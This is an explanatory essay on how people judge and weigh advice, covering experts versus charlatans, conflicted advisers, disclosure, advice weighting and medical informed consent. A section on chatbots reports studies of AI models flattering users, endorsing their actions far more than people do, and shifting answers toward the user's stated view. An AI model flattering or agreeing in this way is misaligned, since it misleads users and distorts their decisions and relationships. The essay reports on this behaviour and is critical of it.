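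In the main version, the "expert" had an 85% chance of giving the correct answer, which at least 70% of a group of academic economists had endorsed. The "charlatan" always gave the answer most popular with ordinary people in an earlier study, and was right on six of the 11 questions, or 55%.

One question was about the chance that a randomly chosen undergraduate would get a merit scholarship if they applied, given that 5% of applicants get it. The popular answer is 5%, but the economists' answer is lower, presumably because the people who normally apply are stronger candidates than the average student.

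The students answered somewhat under half of the questions correctly. The table shows how often a student who gets 47% right would agree with different kinds of adviser if wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options.

| Adviser | Expected agreement with the student |
|---|---|
| Expert, right 85% of the time | 43% |
| Adviser who is right 55% of the time and makes unrelated errors | 34% |
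| Charlatan, who gives the popular answer | 63% |

Because the charlatan makes the same mistakes as most students, an adviser's agreement with the student is evidence that the adviser is the charlatan. On these assumptions, a student would have to get about 73% of the questions right before agreeing with the expert more often than with the charlatan. If the charlatan's errors were unrelated to the student's, agreement would instead be evidence that the adviser is the expert.

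The students then chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them, and earned money for each correct answer. Some knew the advisers' accuracy but not the charlatan's method, so it was reasonable for them to trust the adviser they agreed with. Only 15% of this group chose the expert, compared with 28% of the other students, who had a full explanation of the method.

Feedback slowly improved the students' choices. They went through the questions again, learning the correct answer after each one, and could switch advisers at any time. By the end, 46% of the first group and 52% of the second were using the expert. Someone following Bayes' rule would have been using the expert in 70% to 75% of cases. The students behaved roughly as if they counted each adviser's correct answers but gave their original choice a head start.

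The 2023 experiment made the problem easier. Each question had two options, the expert was always right, and the charlatan was right on four of the ten questions. Choosing the expert paid £3.15, compared with £1.05 for the charlatan.

| What people saw before choosing | Chose the expert |
|---|---|
| Their own answers and both advisers' answers | 32.5% |
| The same, plus how many they had answered correctly | 42% |
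| Another person's answers and score, and both advisers' answers | 34% |

In the last two versions, people could usually identify the expert by counting how often each adviser agreed with them. Someone who got four questions right must have agreed with the expert on exactly four, so if they agreed with one adviser four times and the other six times, the first was the expert. Most people still chose the adviser who had agreed with them more often.

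Vanity doesn't easily explain this, because people did no better when judging from a stranger's answers. Alysandratos and colleagues conclude that people miss the simple principle that agreement is a good guide only for those who already know enough. Their experiments deliberately leave out reasons, reputations and qualifications, so they probably exaggerate how often people would choose a charlatan in an ordinary consultation. The experiments more closely resemble social media, where readers may know little about a stranger beyond that person's opinions.

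### Early success

A client can also test an adviser on an easy question and, if the answer is good, trust the adviser on harder ones. Agnew and colleagues studied this with their videos. Paying off credit-card debt and combining retirement accounts were easy topics, on which most people recognised good advice. Spreading investments across several shares and choosing a fund with low fees were harder.

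Some advisers gave good advice on an easy topic, then bad advice on both hard topics, and finally good advice on the other easy topic. People rated them just as trustworthy, competent and professional as advisers who had been right every time. Other advisers did the reverse, giving good advice only on the hard topics, where clients most needed help. People rated them less trustworthy than everyone except advisers who were always wrong.

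*First Impressions Matter* (2016), the published version of this research, reports that consumers more often follow advisers who give good advice first and bad advice later. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Confirmation Bias*, examined how this happens in a further experiment with 2,003 people. They compared two ways a client might react to advice they can't evaluate. A rational client learns nothing about the adviser from it, while a biased client counts it as good if they already think well of the adviser and as bad if they don't.

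Suppose good advisers give good advice 75% of the time and bad advisers do so 25% of the time. A client who initially thinks an adviser has a 50% chance of being good hears one clearly good recommendation, then three they can't judge.

| After hearing | Rational client's probability that the adviser is good | Biased client's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The clearly good recommendation | 75% | 75% |
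| One unclear recommendation | 75% | 90% |
| Two unclear recommendations | 75% | 96% |
| Three unclear recommendations | 75% | 99% |

People can sensibly follow an adviser on a difficult topic because the adviser has a good record. But if they then treat that advice as a further success, they mistakenly count the original success twice, much as people double-count a newspaper story that several friends repeat.

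Agnew and colleagues estimate that 63% of people were biased in this way. In one of their examples, a rational client and a biased client would both initially pay $176 more for an hour with the adviser who made the better first impression. After three unclear recommendations, the biased client would pay $214 more. These figures depend on a model that assumes everyone is either fully rational or fully biased, and the estimates of what people would pay are very imprecise. The model did predict people's choices better than one that assumed everyone was rational.

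### Similarity and goodwill

People put more trust in those who resemble them, even when the resemblance is irrelevant. In the 2019 paper *Epistemic Spillovers*, Joseph Marks and colleagues let people learn about others' political opinions and skill at sorting geometric shapes. People wrongly concluded that those who shared their politics were better at sorting shapes, and chose to hear from them. Similarity is more relevant when advice depends on taste, such as advice on which film to see.

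Signs of goodwill have a similar effect. In Haran and Weisel's experiments, an adviser first received 10 points, worth real money, and could send either one point or all ten to the participant. The participant received triple the points sent and would later decide how many to return, so sending all ten showed trust. The participant then did a task with advice from the same person.

In one version, people saw a grid of 400 coloured squares for one second and judged which of two colours was more common. The adviser had seen it for eight seconds. When the adviser disagreed with their first answer, people switched 62.5% of the time if the adviser had trusted them, and 37.6% of the time if the adviser had not.

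The participants who had been trusted also had up to 30 points instead of 3, so they might simply have been grateful for the money. But in a later experiment, some people only watched the adviser send points to somebody else, and they still followed the trusting adviser more. Being trusted by a person who then gave no advice had no significant effect on how people treated another adviser. Across three experiments, people thought that trusting advisers had been accurate in about one more round out of eight, although the advice was the same.

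This extra trust brought participants closer to giving the advice the right weight when the adviser had seen more information than they had, but it made them rely on the advice too much when the adviser had seen less. Goodwill isn't evidence that an adviser knows the answer, though it may be a reason to think the adviser won't lie.

### Advisers who profit from their advice

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained people to pose as clients of financial advisers. These people made over 450 visits in and around Boston and New York (Schoar 2025, *Financial Advice*). Some brought portfolios with 30% of the money in sectors that had recently done well. Others brought a sensible mix of cheap index funds, which follow the market.

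The advisers often encouraged clients to chase returns, which suited the advisers' financial interests. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a well-diversified, low-cost portfolio. Agnew and colleagues note that, much like the successful advisers in their videos, these advisers tended to support a client's existing strategy at first and later recommend something quite different. Most of the pretend clients said they would use these advisers for their own investments, even though they knew the advice was often biased.

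Bad advice can also be sincere. Linnainmaa's *Costly Financial Advice* uses detailed records of Canadian advisers and their clients. Advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but most invested their own money the same way they invested their clients'. They traded often, chased returns and preferred expensive funds, and continued to do so after leaving the industry. An adviser who says "I own this fund myself" may therefore be honest but wrong. If most bad advice comes from mistaken beliefs, banning commissions will improve advice less than regulators hope.

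### Does disclosure help?

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is to make advisers disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, describe disclosure as the one element that very different policies share. Disclosure should work if it leads clients to discount the advice enough.

In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, advisers helped clients guess the value of jars of coins. Clients earned more for accurate guesses, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the clients guessed high. Disclosing the conflict could leave clients worse off, because they did not discount the advice enough and advisers exaggerated more after disclosing.

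Suppose a jar is worth $20. Without disclosure, an adviser says $24 and the client takes off $1, for a guess of $23. After disclosure, the adviser says $28 and the client, now more suspicious, takes off $3, for a less accurate guess of $25. Disclosure helps only if the client's extra discount is larger than the adviser's extra exaggeration, and the client can't learn the size of that exaggeration from the disclosure.

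Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied two explanations for the exaggeration. Advisers who expect clients to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel morally entitled to exaggerate because they have given a warning.

Some later experiments found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest helped when clients received feedback or advisers faced penalties. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has become biased without realising it gives no such signal.

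Competition can also protect clients. Deck and Tracy (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*, 2021) ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But reputation can restrain advisers only if clients eventually find out how good the advice was.

Deck and Tracy also review what happened when American laws made drug companies disclose their payments to doctors. In Massachusetts, prescriptions fell for several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. If the law had only removed a bias towards expensive brands, one would expect generic prescriptions to rise. The federal law of 2012 had little effect on the average payment, but companies paid fewer doctors and gave them more. In states that published the payments, payments fell for doctors who had been receiving less than $100 and rose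 for those who had been receiving more.

### Confident and agreeable chatbots

AI chatbots can write fluent, confident answers even when they are wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have relied less on its wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

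*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers that came with the usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal measure of confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Developers can therefore make an AI's confident wording a better guide to whether its answer is right, which is harder to do with a human adviser's manner.

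Chatbots' excessive agreement is harder to correct because users like it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattering answers made people surer they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. People still rated these answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

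If a chatbot would endorse a user's view whether or not the view was right, its endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the user's confidence. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings risk rewarding the chatbots for telling people what they already believe, as charlatans do.

### When trust can replace one's own estimate

The best evidence about an adviser is a record of answers to similar questions, checked against what happened. Such a record can be informative quite quickly. With an expert who is right 85% of the time and a charlatan who is right 55% of the time, each question that only one of them gets right has a likelihood ratio of

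(0.85 × 0.45) / (0.55 × 0.15) = 4.6

in favour of the one who got it right. A client who starts with no idea which is the expert should be 82% sure once one adviser is ahead by one correct answer, and 96% sure once the lead is two. On average, the expert gains a lead of two after about seven questions.

People can test a weather forecaster on seven questions in a week, but they may choose a pension only once or twice and wait decades for the result. Even then, the result of one investment depends heavily on luck. Clients in this position need someone else to track advisers' performance, such as a professional body that tests its members and expels those who fail.

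The questions also have to be hard enough to reveal bad advice. A record on easy topics would not have exposed the advisers in the Australian videos who were wrong about fees and diversification. A good record may also stop being a reliable guide when the adviser's incentives change, for example when an accountant who has always been reliable about tax starts to earn commission on investments.

Trusting an adviser is a rational substitute for working out the probability oneself if the adviser has a good record on comparable questions, knows more than the client and gains nothing from a wrong answer. The client doesn't need to understand the subject, just as people can rely on a rain forecast without knowing any meteorology. A client without such a record to go on can still ask a second adviser who earns nothing from the decision and hasn't heard the first one's opinion. It also helps if the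 client withholds their own opinion until both have answered, so that neither adviser can simply agree with it.

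## How much weight people give to advice

When an adviser gives a client a figure that differs from the client's own estimate, the client has to decide how far to move towards it. Psychologists have studied this decision for decades, mostly with one simple type of experiment.

### Estimate, advice, revised estimate

A participant estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, then sees someone else's estimate and gives a final answer. The weight on advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

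weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 40, hears an adviser say 60, and settles on 46. They have moved 6 of the 20 points toward the advice, so they gave it a weight of 30%. If the true answer is 52, their error has fallen from 12 to 6. If they had moved halfway, to 50, it would have fallen to 2.

A weight of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the advice. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) cites an estimate that people move away from the advice or overshoot it in perhaps fewer than 5% of cases. The formula also works for probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 40%, hears 60% and settles on 46% has given the advice a weight of 0.3.

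### When to go halfway

Yaniv (2012) describes an estimate as the truth plus a random error and a constant bias. Averaging two people's independent estimates improves accuracy because their random errors partly cancel, but it can't remove a bias they share. If both underestimate distances by 20%, their average will too.

*Intuitions about combining opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006) shows that averaging two estimates helps whenever they fall on either side of the truth. If the truth is 52, estimates of 40 and 60 miss by 12 and 8, which is 10 on average, but their midpoint misses by only 2. If the truth is 70, both estimates are too low. They miss by 30 and 10, and their midpoint misses by 20, which is the same as their average error. So averaging is never worse, on average, than picking one of the two at random. Many people in the experiments mistakenly thought that averaging gives only average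 accuracy.

Going exactly halfway is best if the two people are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. If one is more accurate, and neither is biased, the best weight is

best weight on advice = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

where "error" means the typical size of each person's misses. An adviser whose errors are half the size of the client's deserves a weight of 80%, and one whose errors are twice the size deserves 20%. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, points out that many experiments don't report enough to work out the correct weight. A weight below 50% is therefore not always a mistake.

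Averaging can also be wrong for probabilities when each person has separate evidence. For example, two doctors who have each seen one of two independent positive mammograms will give the same probability of cancer, but their evidence together justifies a much higher one. The formula for weight on advice doesn't work in this case, because it divides by the difference between the advice and the first estimate, which is zero.

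### Too little for good advisers, too much for poor ones

Early reviews put the average weight on advice at 20% to 30%. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average of 39%. People give someone else's estimate less weight, relative to their own, than its accuracy deserves, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

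The average weight people gave to advice depended on how the experimenters had described the adviser. It was 32% when the description made the adviser sound bad, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it made the adviser sound good. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference.

To see how much accuracy people lose by using these weights, suppose a client's own estimates are typically off by 10. The three advisers' errors in the table are invented, but the weights people give their advice are the averages from the meta-analysis.

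| Adviser | Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Weight people give | Client's error with the best weight | Client's error with the weight people give |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 | 80% | 48% | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 10 | 50% | 37% | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Poor | 30 | 10% | 32% | 9.5 | 11.8 |

Egocentric discounting loses the client little accuracy with the average adviser, because giving the advice a weight of 37% already brings more than 90% of the possible improvement. The client loses more by treating good and poor advisers too much alike. It would be better to copy the good adviser, which would give an error of 5, and ignore the poor one, which would give an error of 10.

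How far people were from the best weights depends on how accurate their advisers were, which Bailey and colleagues could code for only 35% of their results. They also found signs that studies reporting low weights had gone unpublished. Correcting for this lowers the estimated weight given to good advisers from 48% to 41%, and the weight given to poor ones from 32% to 29%.

Other experiments show both errors more directly. *Context of advice* describes a 2017 study in which people gave some weight to numbers they knew came from a random number generator, although the correct weight was zero. They gave about as much weight to a human adviser with no claim to expertise.

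In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. On average, the advisers were about as accurate as the participants, so the right average weight for their advice was about 50%, but participants gave it 36%.

One adviser was right about 20 percentage points more often than the participants. Its advice raised their accuracy by 16 points, but they were still 6 points less accurate than the adviser, so they would have done better to copy it. Making the best use of all the information would have gained them another 12 points. In a second experiment, Zonca and colleagues told people how accurate they and each adviser were. People gave the advice an average weight of 35%, and overall they came no closer to making the best use of it.

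People also gave more weight to advisers who were more confident on average, even when those advisers were no more accurate. But they responded too little when an adviser was unusually confident about a particular answer, though this was often a useful sign of accuracy.

### What the average hides

The average weight people give to advice can be 35% even if nobody moves about a third of the way towards it. For example, this is the average if four people in ten keep their first estimate, five go exactly halfway and one adopts the advice.

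The weights measured in real data often cluster at 0 and 1, with others spread between them. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) therefore divides the process into two stages. A person first chooses whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise. Only those who compromise then decide how far to move.

*When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, applied this model to more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. Overall, people most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full. The mix varied a lot between people and between studies, and in some studies people declined the advice more often than they compromised.

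Some people seem never to adjust their estimates in response to advice, while others move only perhaps a third of the way towards it. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an earlier experiment on distances between capital cities, they found that people who compromised still favoured their own figure, so people who never move don't account for all of the discounting. To use advice better, those who never move may need a reason to consider it at all, while the others need to move further.

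Some refusals to change an estimate are also harmless. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* reports that people give less weight to advice that is very close to or very far from their own estimate. Someone who says 1,000 kilometres, hears 1,010 and stays at 1,000 scores a weight of zero but loses almost no accuracy. They may also have used the advice to judge how confident to be, since people become much more confident after hearing an estimate close to theirs. Some extra confidence is justified if the adviser reached the figure independently, but the formula doesn't measure changes in confidence.

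### Learning from earlier advice

The formula also doesn't measure what people learn from one question to the next. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) examines whether advice about one distance, such as London to Rome, improves a person's first estimate of another, such as Paris to Madrid.

Advice improved accuracy among 189 students estimating distances between European capitals. Final answers were off by an average of 71% for students without advice and 43% for those with it. But the students with advice were off by only 47% in their first estimate for each question, before they saw advice on it. Learning from earlier questions therefore accounted for about five sixths of the benefit.

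In a second experiment, 132 students estimated the weights of household objects. Some had no adviser. The rest had the best, middle or worst performer from an earlier group of 61 as their adviser, and knew that adviser's rank.

| Adviser | Adviser's average error | Students' first estimates | Students' final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 199% | 201% |
| Worst of 61 | 523% | 235% | 248% |
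| Middle | 150% | 120% | 115% |
| Best of 61 | 33% | 84% | 62% |

Schultze and colleagues think advice gives people a sense of scale. A student who keeps guessing twice as high as the adviser may start to guess lower. In a third experiment, students learned from a good adviser about equally well whether or not they knew the adviser's rank. Across the three experiments, learning accounted for at least three quarters of the benefit of good or moderate advice.

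The share would probably be smaller among people who already know the scale, since these students' estimates were often wildly wrong to begin with. The poor advisers did no statistically significant harm, but students' first estimates were somewhat worse with them in both experiments that tested this. The second experiment had only about 33 students in each group, so real harm could have gone undetected.

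### Why people favour their own estimates

People can average estimates well enough when none of them is their own. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which people who combined two other people's estimates tended to average them, while those who revised their own estimate often ignored the advice, even though both groups had received the same feedback about accuracy.

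Many people think they are better than their advisers, but that experiment found that inflated self-ratings didn't fully explain the discounting. On average, Zonca and colleagues' participants guessed that they had been right 55% of the time and their advisers 56% of the time, yet they gave the advice a weight of only 36%. However, *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* reports that people do give advice less weight when they are sure of their own estimate and have little trust in the advice.

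A more flattering explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested this by secretly mislabelling some of the answers. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw their own answers next to someone else's. On two questions, the answer labelled as someone else's was really the participant's own, and the answer labelled as the participant's own was one they had given for a different country.

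People who remembered their reasons should have returned to their real answer, now presented as advice, and given it a weight above 50%. The 84 participants who didn't notice the swap gave it an average weight of 26%, close to the 20% they gave to real advice. They favoured whichever number was labelled as their own, which also counts against the idea that people stay close to the first number they thought of. When Trouche and colleagues asked another group to answer as fast as possible, the weight was 22%, so people probably weren't inventing reasons for the number either.

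However, someone who doesn't notice a change in their estimate of Russian life expectancy probably never had strong reasons for it. The experiment is weaker evidence about a patient who has thought about an operation for weeks.

Trouche and colleagues propose that people are cautious by default about what others tell them, because an adviser's interests rarely match theirs exactly. Trust in the adviser or a good argument can overcome this caution. *Context of advice* adds that even honest advice can be less useful than one's own opinion. For example, a colleague who recommends a holiday may have thought about it for only two minutes, may not know what the traveller enjoys, or may sound surer than they are.

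It can be sensible for clients to give advice less weight than their own estimates. Suppose four advisers in five are as accurate as the client, with a typical error of 10, and the fifth has a typical error of 30 because they are careless or dishonest. The average squared error of the advice is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 900 = 260. A client who can't tell the advisers apart should give each one's advice a weight of 100 / (100 + 260), or 28%. Early reviews reported weights in this range as evidence of bias.

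But caution can't justify everything people do. Zonca and colleagues' advisers were computer programs with no interests of their own, and people discounted their advice even when they knew how accurate the programs were. People also gave weight to the random number generator, which caution should have led them to ignore.

*Context of advice* describes an experiment in which people discounted advice just as much when they had eight advisers as when they had two. If a person and four advisers are equally accurate and make independent errors, each estimate deserves a fifth of the weight, so the person should give the advisers 80% in total. Advisers who share a source deserve less, but a person would have to suspect a great deal of sharing to justify treating eight advisers like two. Discounting advice by default is reasonable when the adviser is a stranger whose motives are unknown, but it is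 much harder to defend when the adviser has a known record or several independent advisers agree.

### Advice from algorithms

In some experiments, people give less weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In others, they give the algorithm's advice more weight, which is called algorithm appreciation.

*Context of advice* reports a 2009 experiment in which Dilek Önkal and colleagues gave people identical share-price forecasts. People gave the forecasts less weight when they were labelled as coming from a statistical model than when they were labelled as coming from a human expert. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and colleagues found the opposite, with people giving more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. The results may differ partly because some of the human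 advice in Logg's experiments came from earlier participants rather than an expert. People could prefer an expert to an algorithm and an algorithm to another participant without contradicting themselves.

Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed Logg's data and found that both experts and lay people showed algorithm appreciation by adopting an algorithm's advice whole more often, rather than by moving further towards it when they compromised. Copying the advice is useful if the algorithm is much more accurate than the person, but it loses the benefit of averaging when the two are about equally accurate. In the first example, someone who copied the advice of 60 would miss the truth by 8 instead of 2.

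More recent results lean towards appreciation, though people still discount algorithms. Another study, presented at the same conference as Helmer and colleagues' meta-analysis, found appreciation for advice from algorithms, alone or combined with people. Zonca and colleagues' participants gave artificial advisers a weight of 36%, almost the same as the average of 37% for advisers with a neutral description, although the tasks were different.

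Language models may affect people differently from a statistical model that only supplies a number, because they also give reasons. Arguments can overcome people's caution, but Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone makes people more confident. This suggests that people may give too much weight to a weak answer with a long explanation and too little to a strong answer without one. Giving strong answers too little weight is becoming a more serious mistake, because the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters. On similar questions, most people should give these systems well over half the weight.

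A language model may also shift its answer toward the user's opinion, so the advice is no longer independent. Suppose the person in the first example tells a chatbot that they think the answer is 40, and it answers 45 when it would otherwise have answered 60. Moving halfway toward the advice now gives 42.5, which misses the truth by 9.5 instead of 2. The person may also become more confident, because the advice was so close to their own estimate.

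## What weak probability judgement means for informed consent

Doctors and researchers need informed consent before they treat or experiment on someone, and much of what they have to explain involves probability. A patient who misunderstands a surgeon's figures may agree to an operation they would otherwise have refused. This is more serious than the accuracy people lose when they ignore good advice about the distance between two cities.

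### What valid consent requires

Medical ethics usually sets four conditions for valid consent. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists them along with the decision itself. Capacity is the ability to make the decision. Disclosure means the doctor or researcher provides the relevant information, including risks, benefits and alternatives. Understanding means the person grasps this information and sees how it applies to them. Voluntariness means nobody coerces them.

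The law sets a low bar for capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, people lack capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, remember or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a decision. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show a lack of capacity under the Act. Neither does a wrong answer to the mammography problem, and most of the staff and students tested on a similar problem at Harvard Medical School got it wrong.

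### Which risks a doctor must disclose

Nadine Montgomery, who has diabetes, gave birth in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in 1999. Because diabetic women are more likely to have large babies, there was a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. Complications during the delivery left her son with serious disabilities. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, had not warned her of the risk. Dr McLellan did not routinely mention it to diabetic women, because a grave injury to the baby was very unlikely and she expected women who knew about the risk to ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest.

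The Scottish courts applied the Bolam test and ruled against Montgomery. Under that test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously rejected the test for deciding which risks to disclose. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk of a recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, or if the doctor knows or should know that it would matter to this particular patient.

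The judges refused to reduce the importance of a risk to a percentage, because it also depends on what the harm would do to the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and how risky the alternatives are. A 1% chance of a numb fingertip may be trivial to most people but decisive for a violinist. In Montgomery's case, the lower courts had concentrated on the small risk of severe injury to the baby. The Supreme Court looked at the 9% to 10% risk of an obstetric emergency and compared it with the risks of a planned caesarean, which were extremely small for the mother and almost none for the baby.

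The judges also ruled that patients must be able to understand the information. A doctor can't meet the duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or by collecting a signature. Doctors may withhold information about a risk if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but not to prevent a choice the doctor considers wrong.

A doctor must take reasonable care to inform the patient. The doctor could meet this duty even if the patient still understood very little.

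### What people in clinical trials understand

Most of the evidence on understanding comes from clinical trials. In many trials, researchers assign treatments at random and give some participants a placebo, which has no active ingredient. Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of how well participants, or the parents of child participants, understood what they had agreed to.

| What participants had to understand | Share who did |
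|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| At least one specific risk, which they had to name | 54.9% |
| Placebo | 53.3% |
| Random allocation | 52.1% |

Some of these figures are probably too high, since people did better on several topics when they could choose from a list of answers instead of using their own words. Knowing that a risk exists is also easier than knowing how likely it is.

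Tam and colleagues found no improvement over 30 years in how well participants understood trials. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that people may have reached the limit of what they can understand. They add that their analysis may have been too weak to detect an improvement.

The averages hide wide variation between studies. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies in which the share of people who understood random allocation ranged from 10% to 96%. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, analysed 117 studies and also found that people had most trouble with placebos and random allocation. But they put average understanding of placebos at 4.8%, well below the lowest result in the earlier review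 (13%), so the earlier estimate looks more reliable.

People often don't realise how little they have understood. In one Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 51% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14% showed high knowledge when tested.

### How much better presentation helps

People often confuse relative and absolute risk. Suppose a drug prevents some heart attacks but causes some serious bleeding. The table shows what happens over five years to people who take it and people who don't.

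| | Without the drug | With the drug | Relative change | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 4 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 25% lower | 0.1 percentage points lower |
| Serious bleeding | 3 in 1,000 | 4 in 1,000 | 33% higher | 0.1 percentage points higher |

If a drug cuts heart attacks from four to three in 1,000 people and causes one extra serious bleed in 1,000, it helps as many people as it harms. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise "25% fewer heart attacks" and mention "a 0.1-point increase in bleeding", and most readers would think the benefit far outweighed the harm. The 25% figure leaves out the base rate. If 200 people in 1,000 would otherwise have had heart attacks, the same 25% reduction would spare 50 of them. Counts of people, like the natural frequencies in the mammography problem, keep the base rate visible.

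The researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin designed the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares what happens to people who take a drug with what happens to people who don't. HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers* describes their two trials of the box, one with 231 adults and the other with 219. Some participants saw advertisements with the box, and others saw them with the usual summary.

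In WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?*, Woloshin says that when people chose between two heartburn drugs, 68% of those with the box picked the better one, compared with about 30% of those without it. In the trial of drugs to prevent heart disease, Dartmouth Medicine reports that 72% of people with the box correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack, compared with 9% of those without it. Of those without it, 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

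This last result is weak evidence of how well people judge probabilities, because standard drug information often omits the figures they need. Woloshin told WNYC that even official labels sometimes leave out how well a drug works. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, includes a box on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab that readers can use with almost no arithmetic. It shows that the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning, and it shows how often brain swelling or bleeding occurred.

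Decision aids, which can be leaflets, videos or websites, go further by helping people work out which outcomes matter most to them. The latest Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), compares them with usual care. According to Jenkins, in *Benefits of using decision aids highlighted in updated Cochrane review*, the review covers 209 studies with 107,698 participants. People who used the aids knew more, judged risks more accurately and made choices that better matched their values. Their consultations were not much longer. In the 2017 version, the gain in knowledge was 13 points out of 100.

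Consent forms can be improved too. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a real trial of a stroke drug. Each read either the original form or one of two simpler versions with shorter sentences and tables of risks.

| Form | Questions answered correctly | Named the most common risk | Understood random allocation |
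|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 21 pages | 66% | 31% | 57% |
| Simplified, 14 pages | 79% | 68% | 74% |
| Simplified, 3 pages | 69% | 57% | 71% |

Of those who read the original form, 93% felt well informed. The participants were healthy volunteers, and the test partly measured memory because they couldn't look back at the form while answering. But the conditions were the same for all three groups, so the comparison is still good evidence that clearer writing helps.

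People can feel better informed about a risk without knowing more about it. *Improving risk communication* describes an experiment in which 52 people learned about a neurosurgical operation. Those who saw visual aids thought they could explain the risks better, but they remembered no more of the numbers. Repetition may help. In *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial*, African participants described random allocation and placebos more accurately after several information sessions.

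A lottery is the clearest comparison for random allocation, but a 2024 study found that trial participants disliked descriptions linked to gambling and luck (Shiely, Murphy and colleagues, *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*).

### Fear that ignores the odds

Clear numbers help only people who use them, and frightened people sometimes focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this "probability neglect" in 2002.

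Sunstein drew on an experiment, published in 2001, in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. The shock became 99 times as likely, but the amount people would pay rose by less than half.

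The payments were imaginary, and few people have any idea what avoiding a shock is worth in dollars. Someone who names a roughly reasonable sum in both cases may care about the odds but not know how to put a price on them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that frightening outcomes distort the prices people name than that they distort medical decisions.

Dr McLellan expected nearly all diabetic women to choose a caesarean if they knew about the risk to them. Women who made that choice could have been weighing the risk correctly rather than neglecting probability, because a 9% chance of an obstetric emergency is not small and a caesarean was much safer for the baby.

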